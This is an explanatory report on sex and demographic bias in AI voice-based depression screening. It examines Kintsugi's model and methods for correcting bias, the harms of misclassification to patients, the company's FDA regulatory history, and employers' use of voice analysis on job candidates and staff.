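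The obvious remedy for a model trained on too few depressed men is to record more of them. Mazur and colleagues tried this for Kintsugi's study. Women and young people were more likely to sign up, so the researchers placed extra advertisements with pictures of men and older people, but men still made up only 27% of the training set. Abramenko and colleagues had a more balanced sample for the company's later model, with 41% men among 23,743 people.

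Adding male voices can help a model learn how depression sounds in men, provided that enough of the men are depressed. The model can still use sex as a shortcut for predicting depression if depression is more common among the women in the data. Balancing the data so that both sexes have the same rate of depression removes that shortcut, but it doesn't address any difference in how well the model recognises depression in women and men.

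The simplest way to balance a dataset is to discard recordings, as Bailey and Plumbley did. Hu and colleagues tried this on 142 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Depressed men were the smallest of the four groups, with 19 people, so the researchers cut every group to 19. This removed 66 people, including five depressed women. Without balancing, one of their networks detected five of the seven depressed women in the test set and two of the seven depressed men. With balancing, it detected three of each, which made the sensitivities equal but reduced the total detected from seven to six.

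Engineers can also add artificial examples. One method, MixFeat, blends the features of two people who share a sex and a label:

new features = λ × first person + (1 − λ) × second person

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The method keeps all the real recordings, but each artificial male example is interpolated between two real ones, so it can't add a way of sounding depressed that none of the 19 men had. With MixFeat, the same network detected five depressed women and three depressed men.

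### Reweighting, and what dementia research adds

Reweighting breaks the same link between sex and label without discarding anyone. In the DAIC-WOZ training set, each depressed man would count as 1.3 people and each depressed woman as 0.75. When Park and colleagues reweighted insurance records, they nearly closed the gap in sensitivity between Black and White women. A voice model trained on DAIC-WOZ, though, would still have only 14 depressed men to learn from.

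The broadest comparison of corrections for speech models concerns cognitive impairment. In *The Voice of Equity*, Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 2,058 people who were healthy, had mild cognitive impairment or had Alzheimer's disease. They tested SpeechCARE, a network that combines sound and transcript with weights set separately for each recording, and an adapted version of Whisper, a speech recognition network. They measured the share of people labelled correctly, averaged over the three labels, so random guessing would score 33%.

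Before any correction, both networks scored about 46% for people aged 80 or over, far below their scores for the youngest group. Reweighting raised these scores to 59% in SpeechCARE and 55% in the Whisper network. The effects of other corrections varied more between the networks. Voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, raised the score for people with graduate degrees from 46% to 49% in SpeechCARE but lowered it from 44% to 41% in the Whisper network. Changes this small could be due to chance, because the test had only 412 people and the published error bars show how much results varied between training runs, not how much they would vary with different people.

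Reweighting also widened the gap between the sexes. SpeechCARE's score rose from 58% to 72% for women, but only from 57% to 62% for men. Haghbin and colleagues count this as an improvement, though the wider gap made the network less fair by the standard of equal opportunity.

Engineers working on depression detection have to test a correction on their own model. Kintsugi's later model also adapts Whisper, using the same fine-tuning technique, so the Whisper results are probably the more relevant ones. The gains are unlikely to be the same size, because the largest gaps in the dementia study were by age and language, and there was almost no gap by sex to correct. Voice conversion may also work poorly for depression, because it keeps the words but replaces the tone and rhythm of the voice, which a model that ignores words needs to detect depression.

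### Removing sex from the features

A more ambitious approach is to strip the features of information about sex before the model sees them. Yang and colleagues first tried deleting the acoustic features that differed most between women and men. The resulting models flagged at most 7% of women and 1% of men, far fewer than were depressed. The researchers measured fairness as:

equal opportunity = 1 − |sensitivity for men − sensitivity for women|

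A model that flags nobody scores a perfect 1, so the measure means little unless the model also detects depression.

They then tried adversarial training. A network compresses the 88 acoustic features into a smaller set of numbers and rebuilds a feature list from them. Two extra outputs read the compressed numbers, and one predicts depression while the other predicts sex. Training adjusts the network so that the depression output improves and the sex output gets worse. Haghbin and colleagues, who also tested the method, write the quantity to minimise as:

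error in predicting the illness − λ × error in predicting the group

A larger λ removes more information about the group but may also remove signs of the illness. If the method works, a second model trained on the new features can't use sex as a shortcut. It also can't learn signs of depression that differ between women and men, because the features no longer reveal the speaker's sex.

Yang and colleagues got their best result by keeping the ten transformed features most closely related to depression. Balanced accuracy was 65.4% for women and 63.0% for men, up from near chance with the original features, and equal opportunity was 0.976. Judging from the published statistics, this version flagged 14 of 44 women and 20 of 63 men, while 17 of the women and 14 of the men were actually depressed. It correctly flagged about half of the depressed people of each sex, and wrongly flagged about 20%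 of healthy women and 26% of healthy men.

This was the best of 13 settings, and the researchers chose it after seeing the results for the same 107 people. In ten of the 13, the model flagged significantly more men than were depressed. In the worst, it flagged 49 of the 63 men. One likely reason is that the researchers flagged a person if the model flagged any stretch of their speech, and the average person had 158 stretches. If each stretch from a healthy person had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 80% of healthy people would get at least one. Under that rule, a small shift in men's scores could produce many false alarms, though the rule doesn't explain why men fared worse than women.

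### Subtracting the effect of sex

Hu and colleagues correct the prediction without changing the features. They start from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their graph, sex and voice both feed into a combined set of features, which leads to the prediction. Another arrow runs directly from sex to the prediction, and this direct effect is the bias they want to remove. They keep the effect of sex that passes through the combined features because knowing the speaker's sex can help a model interpret the voice.

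The system has one small network that sees only the person's sex and a larger one that sees sex and voice. Training fits both to the labels. At prediction time, the system calculates its answer twice, once normally and once with a learned constant in place of the larger network's output. The second answer is what the system would predict from sex alone, and the system subtracts it:

corrected score = score from sex and voice − score from sex alone

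Suppose that the full system gives a woman log-odds of depression of 0 and a man log-odds of −0.7, and that predicting from sex alone gives −0.5 for women and −1.2 for men. Subtracting the sex-only values from the full system's leaves 0.5 for both, so the man's sex no longer lowers his score. The actual system does the subtraction separately for "depressed" and "not depressed", on a logarithmic scale. The larger network can still learn its own shortcut, because it receives both the speaker's sex and a voice that reveals it.

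The researchers tested two networks, STA and NetVLAD. Readers can work out from the published scores which of the 47 test participants each version flagged.

| Network and correction | Depressed women found (of 7) | Depressed men found (of 7) | Healthy women flagged (of 17) | Healthy men flagged (of 16) | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA, none | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2.64 |
| STA, discarding data | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.96 |
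| STA, MixFeat | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1.37 |
| STA, subtraction | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.72 |
| NetVLAD, none | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.92 |
| NetVLAD, discarding data | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.84 |
| NetVLAD, MixFeat | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1.37 |
| NetVLAD, subtraction | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that their method improved both fairness and accuracy. Accuracy rose from 68% to 70% in one network and from 81% to 83% in the other, a gain of one correctly classified person in each. The method had a larger effect on who was flagged. In the STA network, it found two more depressed men and two fewer depressed women. Both corrected networks flag women less often than men, at 0.72 and 0.75 times the men's rate, whereas the ratio for a perfect detector on this test would be 0.96. The subtraction therefore overcorrected, although the size of the overcorrection is uncertain with so few people.

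In a clinic where more women than men are depressed, even subtracting the effect of sex exactly would leave the scores uncalibrated within each sex, as ignoring sex does.

### Separate thresholds

Setting a separate threshold for each group changes only the score at which the model flags someone. This was the most successful approach in Dang and colleagues' comparison of corrections for models that don't use voice or face data. It can make sensitivity exactly equal across groups on the data used to set the thresholds, but it can't make the model better at telling depressed men from healthy ones.

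If Kintsugi's first model has a single threshold and its scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, lowering the threshold for men by 0.4 standard deviations would raise their sensitivity from 59% to 74%, the same as women's, but reduce their specificity from 84% to about 72%. Among 1,000 men, 60 of them depressed, the model would find eight more depressed men but wrongly flag about 112 more healthy ones, or 14 more false alarms for each additional depressed man it found.

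Raising the women's threshold until their sensitivity fell to 59% would also make sensitivity equal for men and women. The model would then miss 41 of every 100 depressed women instead of 26, without detecting any more depressed men. A rule that requires only equal sensitivity permits this, so it makes sense to set a minimum sensitivity as well.

The main ethical objection to a lower threshold for men is that two people with the same score would get different answers because of their sex. With base rates of 10% for women and 6% for men, the bell curves imply that a woman and a man at the current threshold both have a risk of about 9%, so the different treatment can't be justified by the common argument that the same score can mean different risks in different groups. The lower threshold would flag a man with a 6% risk but not a woman with an 8% risk. One remaining defence is that depressed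 men deserve the same chance of detection as depressed women. Another is that questionnaires understate men's risk, but that argument needs evidence from interviews.

Using separate thresholds for each group also raises practical problems. A clinic has to decide which threshold applies to someone who is non-binary or prefers not to state their sex. Adding age and ethnicity would require dozens of thresholds, many of them based on a handful of people. Thresholds can also shift errors from one group to another. In the dementia study, a version of this method raised the Whisper network's score for people aged 80 or over to 59%, but lowered the youngest group's score from roughly 80% to 68%. In Jiang and colleagues' study, fairer thresholds lowered the F1 score.

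Whether a system may legally use different thresholds for different groups depends on what it is used for. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different sexes or races in employment tests. In health care, the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by sex, race and age in programmes that receive federal money, but it does not mention thresholds for depression scores. One patient might object to a threshold that depends on sex, while another might object to a single threshold that misses more men, and it is not settled which argument would win.

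### Withholding a result when unsure

Kintsugi's first model gave no answer for scores in its middle band and recommended further evaluation instead. This can prevent mistakes if everyone in the band then gets a questionnaire or an interview. But if a busy clinic treats "no answer" as "no sign of depression", people in the band are no better off than if the model had missed them.

Withholding results can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose a model assesses 100 depressed women and 100 depressed men. It withholds a result for 10 of the women and 40 of the men, then flags 63 women and 42 men. Studies like Kintsugi's calculate sensitivity only among people who got a result, so it would be 70% for both sexes even though the model identified 21 fewer men than women.

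In Kintsugi's study, the model withheld results at fairly similar rates across groups. Figures in the supplement by Mazur and colleagues imply that it gave no answer to about 20% of White and Hispanic participants, 21% of Asian or Pacific Islander participants and 22% of Black participants, with a similarly small difference between women and men. Participants without an answer were 36.0 years old on average, compared with 37.3 for the whole validation set. These figures combine depressed and healthy people, but a rough estimate from the same bell curves suggests that the model withheld a result from 22% of depressed men and 19% of depressed women, which would be a small difference.

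Software released with the later model lets a clinic choose how many results to withhold. An example in *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)* seeks the highest specificity while keeping sensitivity at 80% or above and withholding no more than 35% of results. The 35% limit applies to the whole sample, so a clinic would have to check separately whether most of the withheld results come from one group.

### A commercial model open to audit

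When Kintsugi closed, Chang listed methods to "reduce bias" among the work the company was giving away. The most useful part for an audit is *dam-dataset*, which has 8,113 rows for validation and 7,034 for testing. Each row pairs the model's scores for one recording with the speaker's answers to every PHQ-9 question and to the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire. The dataset also has fields for age, gender, ethnicity, income, US state and preferred language. An outsider can set thresholds on the validation rows, apply them to the test rows and compare the errors across any of these groups.

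The original test set included 5,353 people, about 2,180 of them men and 630 Black, so an audit could measure the gap between the sexes far more precisely than any study using DAIC-WOZ. The audit could also show whether the model misses people whose main symptom is low mood more often than people whose main symptom is tiredness. But the test set included only about 43 Native Americans. Some people made several recordings, so an auditor has to count people instead of rows.

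The release leaves out recordings with less than 30 seconds of speech, the minimum the model needs. About 28% of the 9,810 recordings in the original test set are missing. Long pauses and slow speech are possible signs of depression, and people who speak little may be the most likely to be excluded. An audit of the released scores would not reveal this. Kintsugi also withheld the audio for privacy, so nobody can recalculate the scores, although the model is available to run on new recordings.

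To test whether their model responds to the voice and not just the words, Abramenko and colleagues cloned the voices of speakers in 590 recordings and had the clones read a passage from *Frankenstein*. Sensitivity and specificity fell from 70% to 62% but stayed above chance, which the researchers take as evidence of vocal signs of depression. However, a cloned voice also keeps the speaker's apparent sex and age, so some of the remaining accuracy could come from those traits. An audit of the released data could help show how much of the model's performance they explain.

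One step in training may have encouraged such a shortcut. The researchers penalised the model for giving different scores to two clips of the same voice. This improved its accuracy, but sex and age don't change between clips, so relying on them is an easy way to avoid the penalty. The model's depression and anxiety scores also have a correlation of 0.999, compared with 0.846 for the questionnaire totals. The two scores therefore carry almost the same information, and any unfairness in one will almost certainly appear in the other.

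No one outside Kintsugi appears to have published an audit of its model's scores by sex, age or ethnicity, but researchers are already building on the model. *HiMA-MDD* (Chen and Peng, 2026) turns the model's depression and anxiety estimates into written descriptions. A group of language-model agents then uses these descriptions, the transcript and other acoustic measures to score interviews from E-DAIC. If Kintsugi's model underestimates depression in men, systems that use its estimates could do the same.

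### Why none of these methods repairs a biased label

All of these corrections treat the label, a questionnaire result, as correct. Balancing and reweighting count a depressed man whom the questionnaire missed as healthy. Adversarial training keeps whatever predicts the questionnaire result, and subtraction starts from networks trained on the same results. Separate thresholds equalise sensitivity only among people the questionnaire identified as depressed.

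The hypothetical questionnaire identifies 85 of 100 depressed women and 60 of 100 depressed men. If a corrected voice model detected 80% of those people in each sex, and nobody the questionnaire missed, an audit against the questionnaire would show no gap. The model would still find 68 of the depressed women and only 48 of the depressed men.

The dementia study had a related problem, because all its Mandarin speakers had mild cognitive impairment and both networks learned to give that label to anyone speaking Mandarin. Their measured sensitivity was therefore close to 100% for Mandarin speakers, higher than for English or Spanish speakers, and no correction changed the pattern. Haghbin and colleagues had to bring in a second set of recordings, which included 40 healthy speakers, to test the networks on Mandarin at all. The equivalent for depression is to interview people who screened negative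 on the questionnaire.

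## What happens to patients who are misclassified?

A wrong score does harm through what people do, or stop doing, because of it. In the invented example, the woman at the laptop scored 0.67, and the man who behaved exactly as she did scored 0.48 because of his sex. Suppose both attend a clinic that uses a threshold of 0.5. The man has major depression and the woman doesn't, despite her PHQ-8 total of 11, but the system flags her and clears him.

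### From the score to the medical record

Patients screened with software from Canary Speech or Kintsugi may never see their scores. Canary Speech (2026) offers American clinics voice screening for depression and anxiety. In a typical visit, the company says, the clinician gets the patient's consent and records 40 seconds of speech on a phone or tablet. The result appears on the clinician's device 10 to 15 seconds later. The software is compatible with three widely used electronic health record systems, so a clinic could store the result in the patient's chart. Kintsugi designed its software to run in the background of telehealth visits and calls, and to prompt the clinician to explore further.

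The woman's doctor sees the flag and asks her to fill in the PHQ-9. She scores 11, which is weaker confirmation than it looks because the model learned from questionnaire results, so the two tests tend to be wrong about the same patients. Only further questions would show that she has too few symptoms for major depression and might, for example, be anaemic. If the doctor asks them, resolving the false alarm takes a few minutes. If not, the doctor may add "depression" to her list of diagnoses and perhaps write a prescription.

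When the system misses a man's depression, his doctor sees no flag and has no new reason to ask about his mood, whereas a false alarm at least prompts a second look.

### Delay and false reassurance

When a voice analysis misses a man's depression, the harm depends on what his doctor would otherwise have done. If the doctor would never have asked about his mood, the wrong result changes nothing. But a doctor who had noticed that he seemed withdrawn might be reassured by the result and put off asking about his mood until the next visit, which could be a year away.

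The risk is greater if a clinic uses the voice score instead of the PHQ-9. Its ninth question asks directly about thoughts of death or self-harm, and a depression score from a voice can't replace the answer. At a public meeting in November 2025, Jay Gupta of the FDA said the possible risks of software that assesses mental health include failing to recognise a crisis such as suicide or mania, delaying diagnosis, and failing to notice that a patient is getting worse.

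### Treatment, records and appointments

For the woman, the most direct harm would be needless treatment. Antidepressants can cause nausea, sexual problems and withdrawal symptoms. A wrong diagnosis can also stop a doctor from looking for the real cause, such as anaemia. Pamela Scott, another speaker from the FDA, gave a similar example in which software that treats patients misreads the symptoms of a physical illness and the illness gets worse.

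The label may stay with the woman after her treatment ends. Later doctors might attribute new complaints to depression, and she might feel ashamed of a diagnosis she should never have received. American health insurers generally can't refuse her or charge more because of a past illness, but life and disability insurers can often take a history of depression into account. She can ask the clinic to correct her record, though the clinic can refuse if it considers the entry accurate.

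False alarms also take up other patients' appointments. In the earlier illustration, Kintsugi's first model flagged 354 of 1,000 women, 74 of them correctly. Interviewing all 354 for half an hour each would take 177 hours and find about twice as many depressed women as interviewing 354 women at random. But if the flagged women displaced patients who had asked for help, half of whom were depressed, the clinic would find fewer depressed people in the same number of hours.

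### Which harms are documented?

The side effects of antidepressants are well documented, but there is much less evidence on how often a wrong score from voice analysis leads to a needless prescription, a lost insurance policy or a delayed diagnosis. *Using voice and speech data in healthcare* (Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 articles on the ethical, legal and social effects of analysing patients' voices. It found concerns about bias, discrimination and misuse, but a lack of robust empirical research. By its count of article types, only about nine were surveys, interview studies or other original research, and most of the rest were reviews and opinion pieces.

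The evidence of benefit is no stronger. According to the FDA transcript, Chang told the November meeting about a behavioural health clinic that had used Kintsugi's software over a few hundred visits. She said a veteran came for help with post-traumatic stress disorder, and the software also flagged depression at the first visit instead of the fifth or sixth. She credited the software with halving the number of patients who dropped out, but she mentioned no comparison group, so other changes at the clinic could explain the decrease. The veteran's case shows how a correct flag could help, but one case can't establish how often the software is right.

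### Do clinicians correct a wrong score?

Canary Speech requires a clinician to review each result, which would prevent most harm if clinicians reliably recognised the wrong ones. An experiment on depression treatment suggests they may not. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in writing. Some descriptions came with software recommendations, some of which were wrong. Overall, the recommendations did not make the clinicians' choices significantly more accurate, as judged against a panel of experts. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation, clinicians made worse choices than they did unaided.

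The experiment tested choices of drug, not diagnoses, and used written cases, which can leave out things a real patient would say. It therefore can't show how often doctors would accept a wrong depression flag. But it suggests that an explanation isn't enough to protect clinicians from a wrong answer. A voice score may be even harder to check, since a doctor can't hear the combination of features that produced it.

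Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and trust the system too little. At the November meeting, a speaker noted that people often ignore alerts when they receive too many, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). If four out of five flags are wrong, as in the example above, a busy doctor may start to dismiss them all, which harms the depressed patients whom the system flagged correctly.

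It is also unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Nicholas Jacobson, a Dartmouth researcher who develops a therapy chatbot, told the committee that developers should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily pointed out that liability usually falls on the organisations that use the software. Before buying a detector, a clinic therefore has a strong reason to ask how it performs on patients like its own.

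### How well do doctors do without it?

Doctors often miss depression too. *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care* (Mitchell, Vaze and Rao, 2009) pooled studies that compared general practitioners' unaided judgements with structured or semi-structured interviews. The doctors recognised depression in 50.1% of patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 81.3% of those who did not. They did better when they could reassess patients over several months, so results from a single visit understate how well a regular doctor can do.

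Chang argues that even an imperfect detector would reach many people whom clinics now overlook. By her figures, American primary-care clinics screen for depression and anxiety in only about 4% of visits. If software analysed every visit and withheld a result from 35% of patients, the other 65% would get one, which Kintsugi presents as a 15-fold increase in screening.

The comparison exaggerates the gain. The 4% refers to visits, not people. If each patient made three visits a year and was screened at most once, 4% of visits would cover 12% of patients. The 15-fold figure also counts every result as a benefit, even if it is wrong. And patients who don't get a questionnaire still see a doctor who may notice that they are depressed.

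The table covers 2,000 hypothetical patients, half of them women, with the same base rates as before, 10% for women and 6% for men. In it, the doctors have the accuracy that Mitchell and colleagues found. The voice tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 75%, the figure in Chang's argument, and is assumed to withhold a result from 35% of patients.

| | Doctor alone | Voice tool alone | Either one |
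|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed patients identified (of 160) | 80 | 78 | 119 |
| Healthy patients wrongly identified (of 1,840) | 344 | 299 | 587 |

On its own, the tool finds about as many depressed patients as the doctors do, with slightly fewer false alarms. Its main value would be in finding patients the doctors miss. The last column assumes that the doctors and the tool make unrelated mistakes. In that case, using both would find 39 more depressed patients and add 243 false alarms, about six for each extra patient. If both tended to miss the same people, the gain would be smaller.

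Chang recommends giving a questionnaire to patients without a result, who number 700 in this example. That would find more cases but bring back much of the paperwork the software is supposed to save. If a clinic could manage 700 questionnaires, it could also consider giving them to a third of its patients without buying any software.

### Would the gain reach the people the tool misses?

Suppose doctors recognise half of depressed patients of each sex, and Kintsugi's first model detects those they miss at the rates reported in its published study (74% for women and 59% for men). Doctors and software together would then find 87% of depressed women and 80% of depressed men. Both groups would be better off than before, but women would gain more, creating a gap of 7 percentage points.

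The men might gain less than this, because the model may also miss those who play down their symptoms to a doctor. If it detected only 30% of the depressed men whom doctors missed, the combined figure for men would be 65%. The women's figure would probably fall too if the same were true of them, so the final gap is hard to predict.

The outcome is worse if doctors rely on the score instead of their own judgement. If they also took a withheld result to mean that the patient was well, the software alone would identify about 60% of depressed women but only about 46% of depressed men, fewer than the 50% that doctors find unaided. The software could therefore harm men if it replaced a doctor's questions, even though it could help them as an extra check. These figures are rough, because the studies of doctors used interviews to determine who was depressed, while Kintsugi's study used the PHQ-9.

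Some people would gain little even from an accurate detector. It can't assess people who never see a doctor, and a clinic may have no treatment to offer an uninsured patient who is flagged. Chang described the software as "language-agnostic", but the later model's documentation warns about language and accent. The FDA's advisers feared that fully automated care would leave poorer communities with software while others continued to see clinicians, which could widen the inequalities that the software was meant to reduce.

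### Analysing a voice in the background

Chang also called the software "invisible to the patient". This may only mean that patients have nothing extra to do, and a clinic could still ask for their consent first. But a patient who hears that a call "may be recorded for quality purposes" would not expect software to estimate whether they are depressed. Some American states, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to agree to a recording, but a patient who does so has not agreed to a health assessment.

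In the FDA transcript, Gupta gives voice and face analysis as examples of functions that patients may not recognise as medical. The agency considers whether patients understand how such software works and which of their data it uses. Malo and colleagues write that patients can experience continuous recording as surveillance, and that it can capture other people, such as caregivers. If a daughter answers questions for her father, her voice could be included in his assessment unless the software separates the speakers correctly.

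Consent also makes mistakes easier to correct. A patient who knows about the analysis can mention a cold or a sleepless night, ask to see the score, or object to the clinic keeping it.

Asking for consent may also change who benefits from the software, because people who distrust health services may refuse more often. A clinic can reduce this problem by offering people who refuse a questionnaire or a conversation instead, and by telling patients that refusing won't affect their care.

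### Kintsugi and the FDA

Kintsugi sought authorisation through the FDA's De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk. If the agency authorises such a device, it can set special requirements for all devices of that type, such as clinical testing and warnings on the label. Later products can follow a simpler route by showing they are equivalent to the first. A decision on Kintsugi's model could have set the standard for other voice detectors, including how well they must work for different groups.

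Kintsugi had four one-hour meetings with the agency, one a year from 2022 to 2025. The topics included what the model should be compared with, the design of the main trial and the lowest acceptable accuracy. Kintsugi does not list results by sex, age or ethnicity among the topics, though they could have come up under trial design. The main trial compared the model with clinical interviews lasting one and a half to two hours.

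Kintsugi shut down in February 2026. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, puts the cost of Kintsugi's regulatory work at $16 million. *4 Years in Limbo*, from the start-up newsletter Nico, gives a similar figure and adds that Chang needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish.

Accounts differ on whether Kintsugi ever applied to the FDA. Its slides for the November meeting mention a trial "in its FDA De Novo submission", which suggests that it had. But Chang told the committee that the study "is being submitted", and the FDA minutes describe the submission as "upcoming". The slides also show that in 2025 the company was still discussing the design of further studies with the agency. It could not have filed on the day of the meeting. McCarty (2025) reports in *US federal shutdown bites FDA* that the agency could not accept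 new applications that required a fee during the government shutdown, which was still going on when the committee met.

Later accounts also suggest that Kintsugi never filed its full application. Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, a report for The Verge based partly on an interview with Chang, writes that the money ran out while the company was "waiting for its final submission". In her closing letter, Chang says that the company "navigated" the De Novo path but doesn't say that it filed. Innolitics states outright that it never did. Kintsugi almost certainly held preliminary talks but never filed, so the FDA never ruled on whether the model was safe and effective. The closure therefore isn't evidence that the agency found the model inaccurate or biased.

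Chang blames slow reviews for the failure. She told Hart that much of the time went into teaching the regulator about AI, and told the committee that each round of feedback took a hundred days or more. The delay harms patients if the model would have found depression that doctors now miss. But the long interviews were the best available test of whether the model detects depression or only reproduces questionnaire answers. With less evidence, the company might have reached the market sooner without anyone knowing how many depressed men the model missed.

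### What the FDA has authorised, and what it asks for

The November meeting was mainly about generative AI, such as therapy chatbots, but the advice is also relevant to detectors. The committee considered software that diagnoses depression without a clinician much riskier than software that supports a clinician. According to the FDA minutes, an accurate diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and recognising suicidal thoughts, and the committee did not think current AI could do this reliably. It wanted close agreement with clinicians and extensive randomised trials before software is used to diagnose without a clinician, and even stronger evidence for children.

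The Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* describes a similar app, which analysed counselling sessions to judge students' risk of suicide. More than 80 schools in Cincinnati used it before the company, Clarigent Health, vacated its office in early 2025.

The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), prepared for the same meeting, stated that none of the more than 1,200 AI devices authorised by then was for mental health. Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, points out that the agency's list includes six AI aids for diagnosing autism, which the FDA's paper counts as a mental illness. Those aids give a clinician an estimate of whether a child has autism, much as a voice detector would for depression.

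Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, counted 1,614 authorised AI devices in September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for mental health. That finding does not directly cover voice detectors, because a model that only returns a score is not generative. The FDA cleared Motivista in July 2026, but it is a digital treatment for some symptoms of schizophrenia and does not detect illness. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risks and monitor them after release.

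The FDA's most relevant advice on fairness, in draft guidance from January 2025, is that developers of AI devices should report performance separately for groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. Separate reporting would reveal a gap like the one in Kintsugi's study, but the draft sets no limit on how large a gap may be. Moen reports that the guidance was still a draft in September 2026, and its recommendations are not binding.

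A company may also try to sell a detector without FDA review. Canary Speech calls its product "clinical decision support" and lists privacy and security certifications under regulatory approval, but no FDA authorisation. American law exempts some decision-support software if clinicians can check the basis for its advice. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses certain medical signals, such as a heart trace, and whether a recorded voice counts as one is debatable. Other companies describe their products as general wellness tools, which the FDA allows for claims about managing stress but not about treating an anxiety disorder.

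Another company could build on the software Kintsugi released publicly, but Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that released software often lacks the detailed training and testing records that regulators expect. The company would probably have to add its own data and run its own trials. If it interviewed enough depressed men, older people and members of ethnic minorities, it could use clinicians' diagnoses to measure the gaps seen in Kintsugi's questionnaire-based study.

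## What happens when employers use these inferences?

When an AI system flags someone for depression, a clinician should follow up with more questions. An employer might instead deny the person a job or promotion, and they may never learn why.

Employers could use such software to score job candidates, monitor staff, or offer staff voluntary wellbeing checks. The best-documented products for hiring and monitoring score qualities such as communication skill, energy or empathy, and don't claim to detect depression. But depression can slow speech and flatten the voice, so a depressed person may get a low score for energy even though nobody set out to measure their health. This is hard for a vendor to test for, because it would have to know which candidates were depressed.

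### Interviews and call centres

HireVue, an American company that sells automated video interviews, announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces, but it still offers automated scoring of what they say. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), software transcribes the answers, a language model interprets the transcript, and another model scores it against the skills the job requires. A mistake in the transcript can therefore lower the final score. The complaint cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers.

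The complaint is against HireVue and the software company Intuit, on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She says she had worked for Intuit for five tax seasons and earned a bonus in each when she applied to become a seasonal manager in 2024. She asked for human captioning during the video interview. Intuit told her that the interview software had subtitles, but she couldn't find a way to turn them on and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions. Intuit rejected her, and she later received an email with the advice to "practice active listening". The ACLU argues that the software probably scored her lower because of her disability and race.

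The evidence that software scored D.K. is indirect. She inferred it from the email's return address and generic wording. HireVue rejects the complaint and says that Intuit did not use its AI assessment in this interview. The case also doesn't involve depression. But even D.K., who knew Intuit well and had already raised concerns about HireVue with Intuit's accessibility team, couldn't tell whether software had scored her. A candidate whose depression lowered their score would be in a worse position, because there might be no visible clue such as a missing subtitle.

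Intuit used software to measure how closely staff followed a script on customer calls. D.K. also alleges that this software got her words wrong and reported that she was departing from the script when she wasn't. Her supervisors told her that they couldn't measure this more accurately, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat.

Some employers monitor how staff sound as well as what they say. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the insurer MetLife was using software from Cogito with about 1,500 call-centre employees. The software displayed a heart if an employee didn't sound empathetic enough and a coffee cup if they sounded sleepy. Tiredness and slow speech are on the depression questionnaire, so a depressed employee might see the coffee cup more often. The prompts are a nuisance if only the employee sees them, but they could affect the employee's pay if a manager sees a monthly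 total.

Wellbeing programmes are where employers are most likely to use tools sold openly as detectors of depression or stress. This use is also the least documented, because employers rarely publish how many staff take part, how many are flagged or whether anyone receives treatment as a result.

### Signals that workers can't edit

An employer could ask staff to fill in the PHQ-9, but Takano, Mizuguchi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Depressive Symptom Class from Voice* that people who take a depression test for job-related reasons may give false answers to protect their pay or career. They offer this as one reason to look for objective signs of depression, including in the voice.

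Their experiment doesn't test whether a model can detect depression from the voice of a worker who would hide it. They recorded hospital patients who were already in treatment and had no job at stake. The model separated 37 patients whose main problem was inactivity from 40 whose main problem was insomnia, with 79% accuracy. To test whether it can detect hidden depression, researchers would need to record people who had a reason to seem well, then use confidential interviews to find out who was depressed.

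Even if the claim is right, it is an argument against using voices in this way. Someone who hides depression from an employer is often making a reasonable choice, especially if they do their job well. A questionnaire lets them make that choice, because they can refuse it or leave a question blank. They can't stop speaking if their job is to answer the phone, and an employee who fears for their job isn't free to refuse a voice assessment. Voice analysis appeals to employers because workers can't withhold their voices, but for the same reason workers can't freely consent to it.

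Workers may also find ways to change how they sound. For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers, who saw emotion-monitoring software as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers suggest that workers may put on the expected emotions to keep their real ones private, which takes effort and is probably hardest for people who are depressed. Corvite and colleagues (2023) analysed written survey answers from 395 American adults about being subject to such software at work. Some expected benefits, such as support for their wellbeing, but the risks respondents described outweighed these. They feared for their jobs and worried about stigma, including over mental health. Some expected to act as the software required, and others expected to quit. Because the survey asked about perceived benefits and risks, it is better evidence of what people fear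 than of how often those harms occur.

### Screening 1,000 employees

Suppose an employer screens 1,000 employees, 5% of whom are depressed, using software with the same sensitivity (71.3%) and specificity (73.5%) as Kintsugi's first model. Suppose also that the software gives everyone a definite answer.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 252 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 698 | 712 |
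| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Seven of every eight flagged employees are not depressed. If these were job candidates and the employer rejected everyone flagged, it would turn away 252 people without depression to reduce the share of depressed people among the remaining candidates from 5% to 2%. It would also turn away 36 depressed people, many of whom could do the job.

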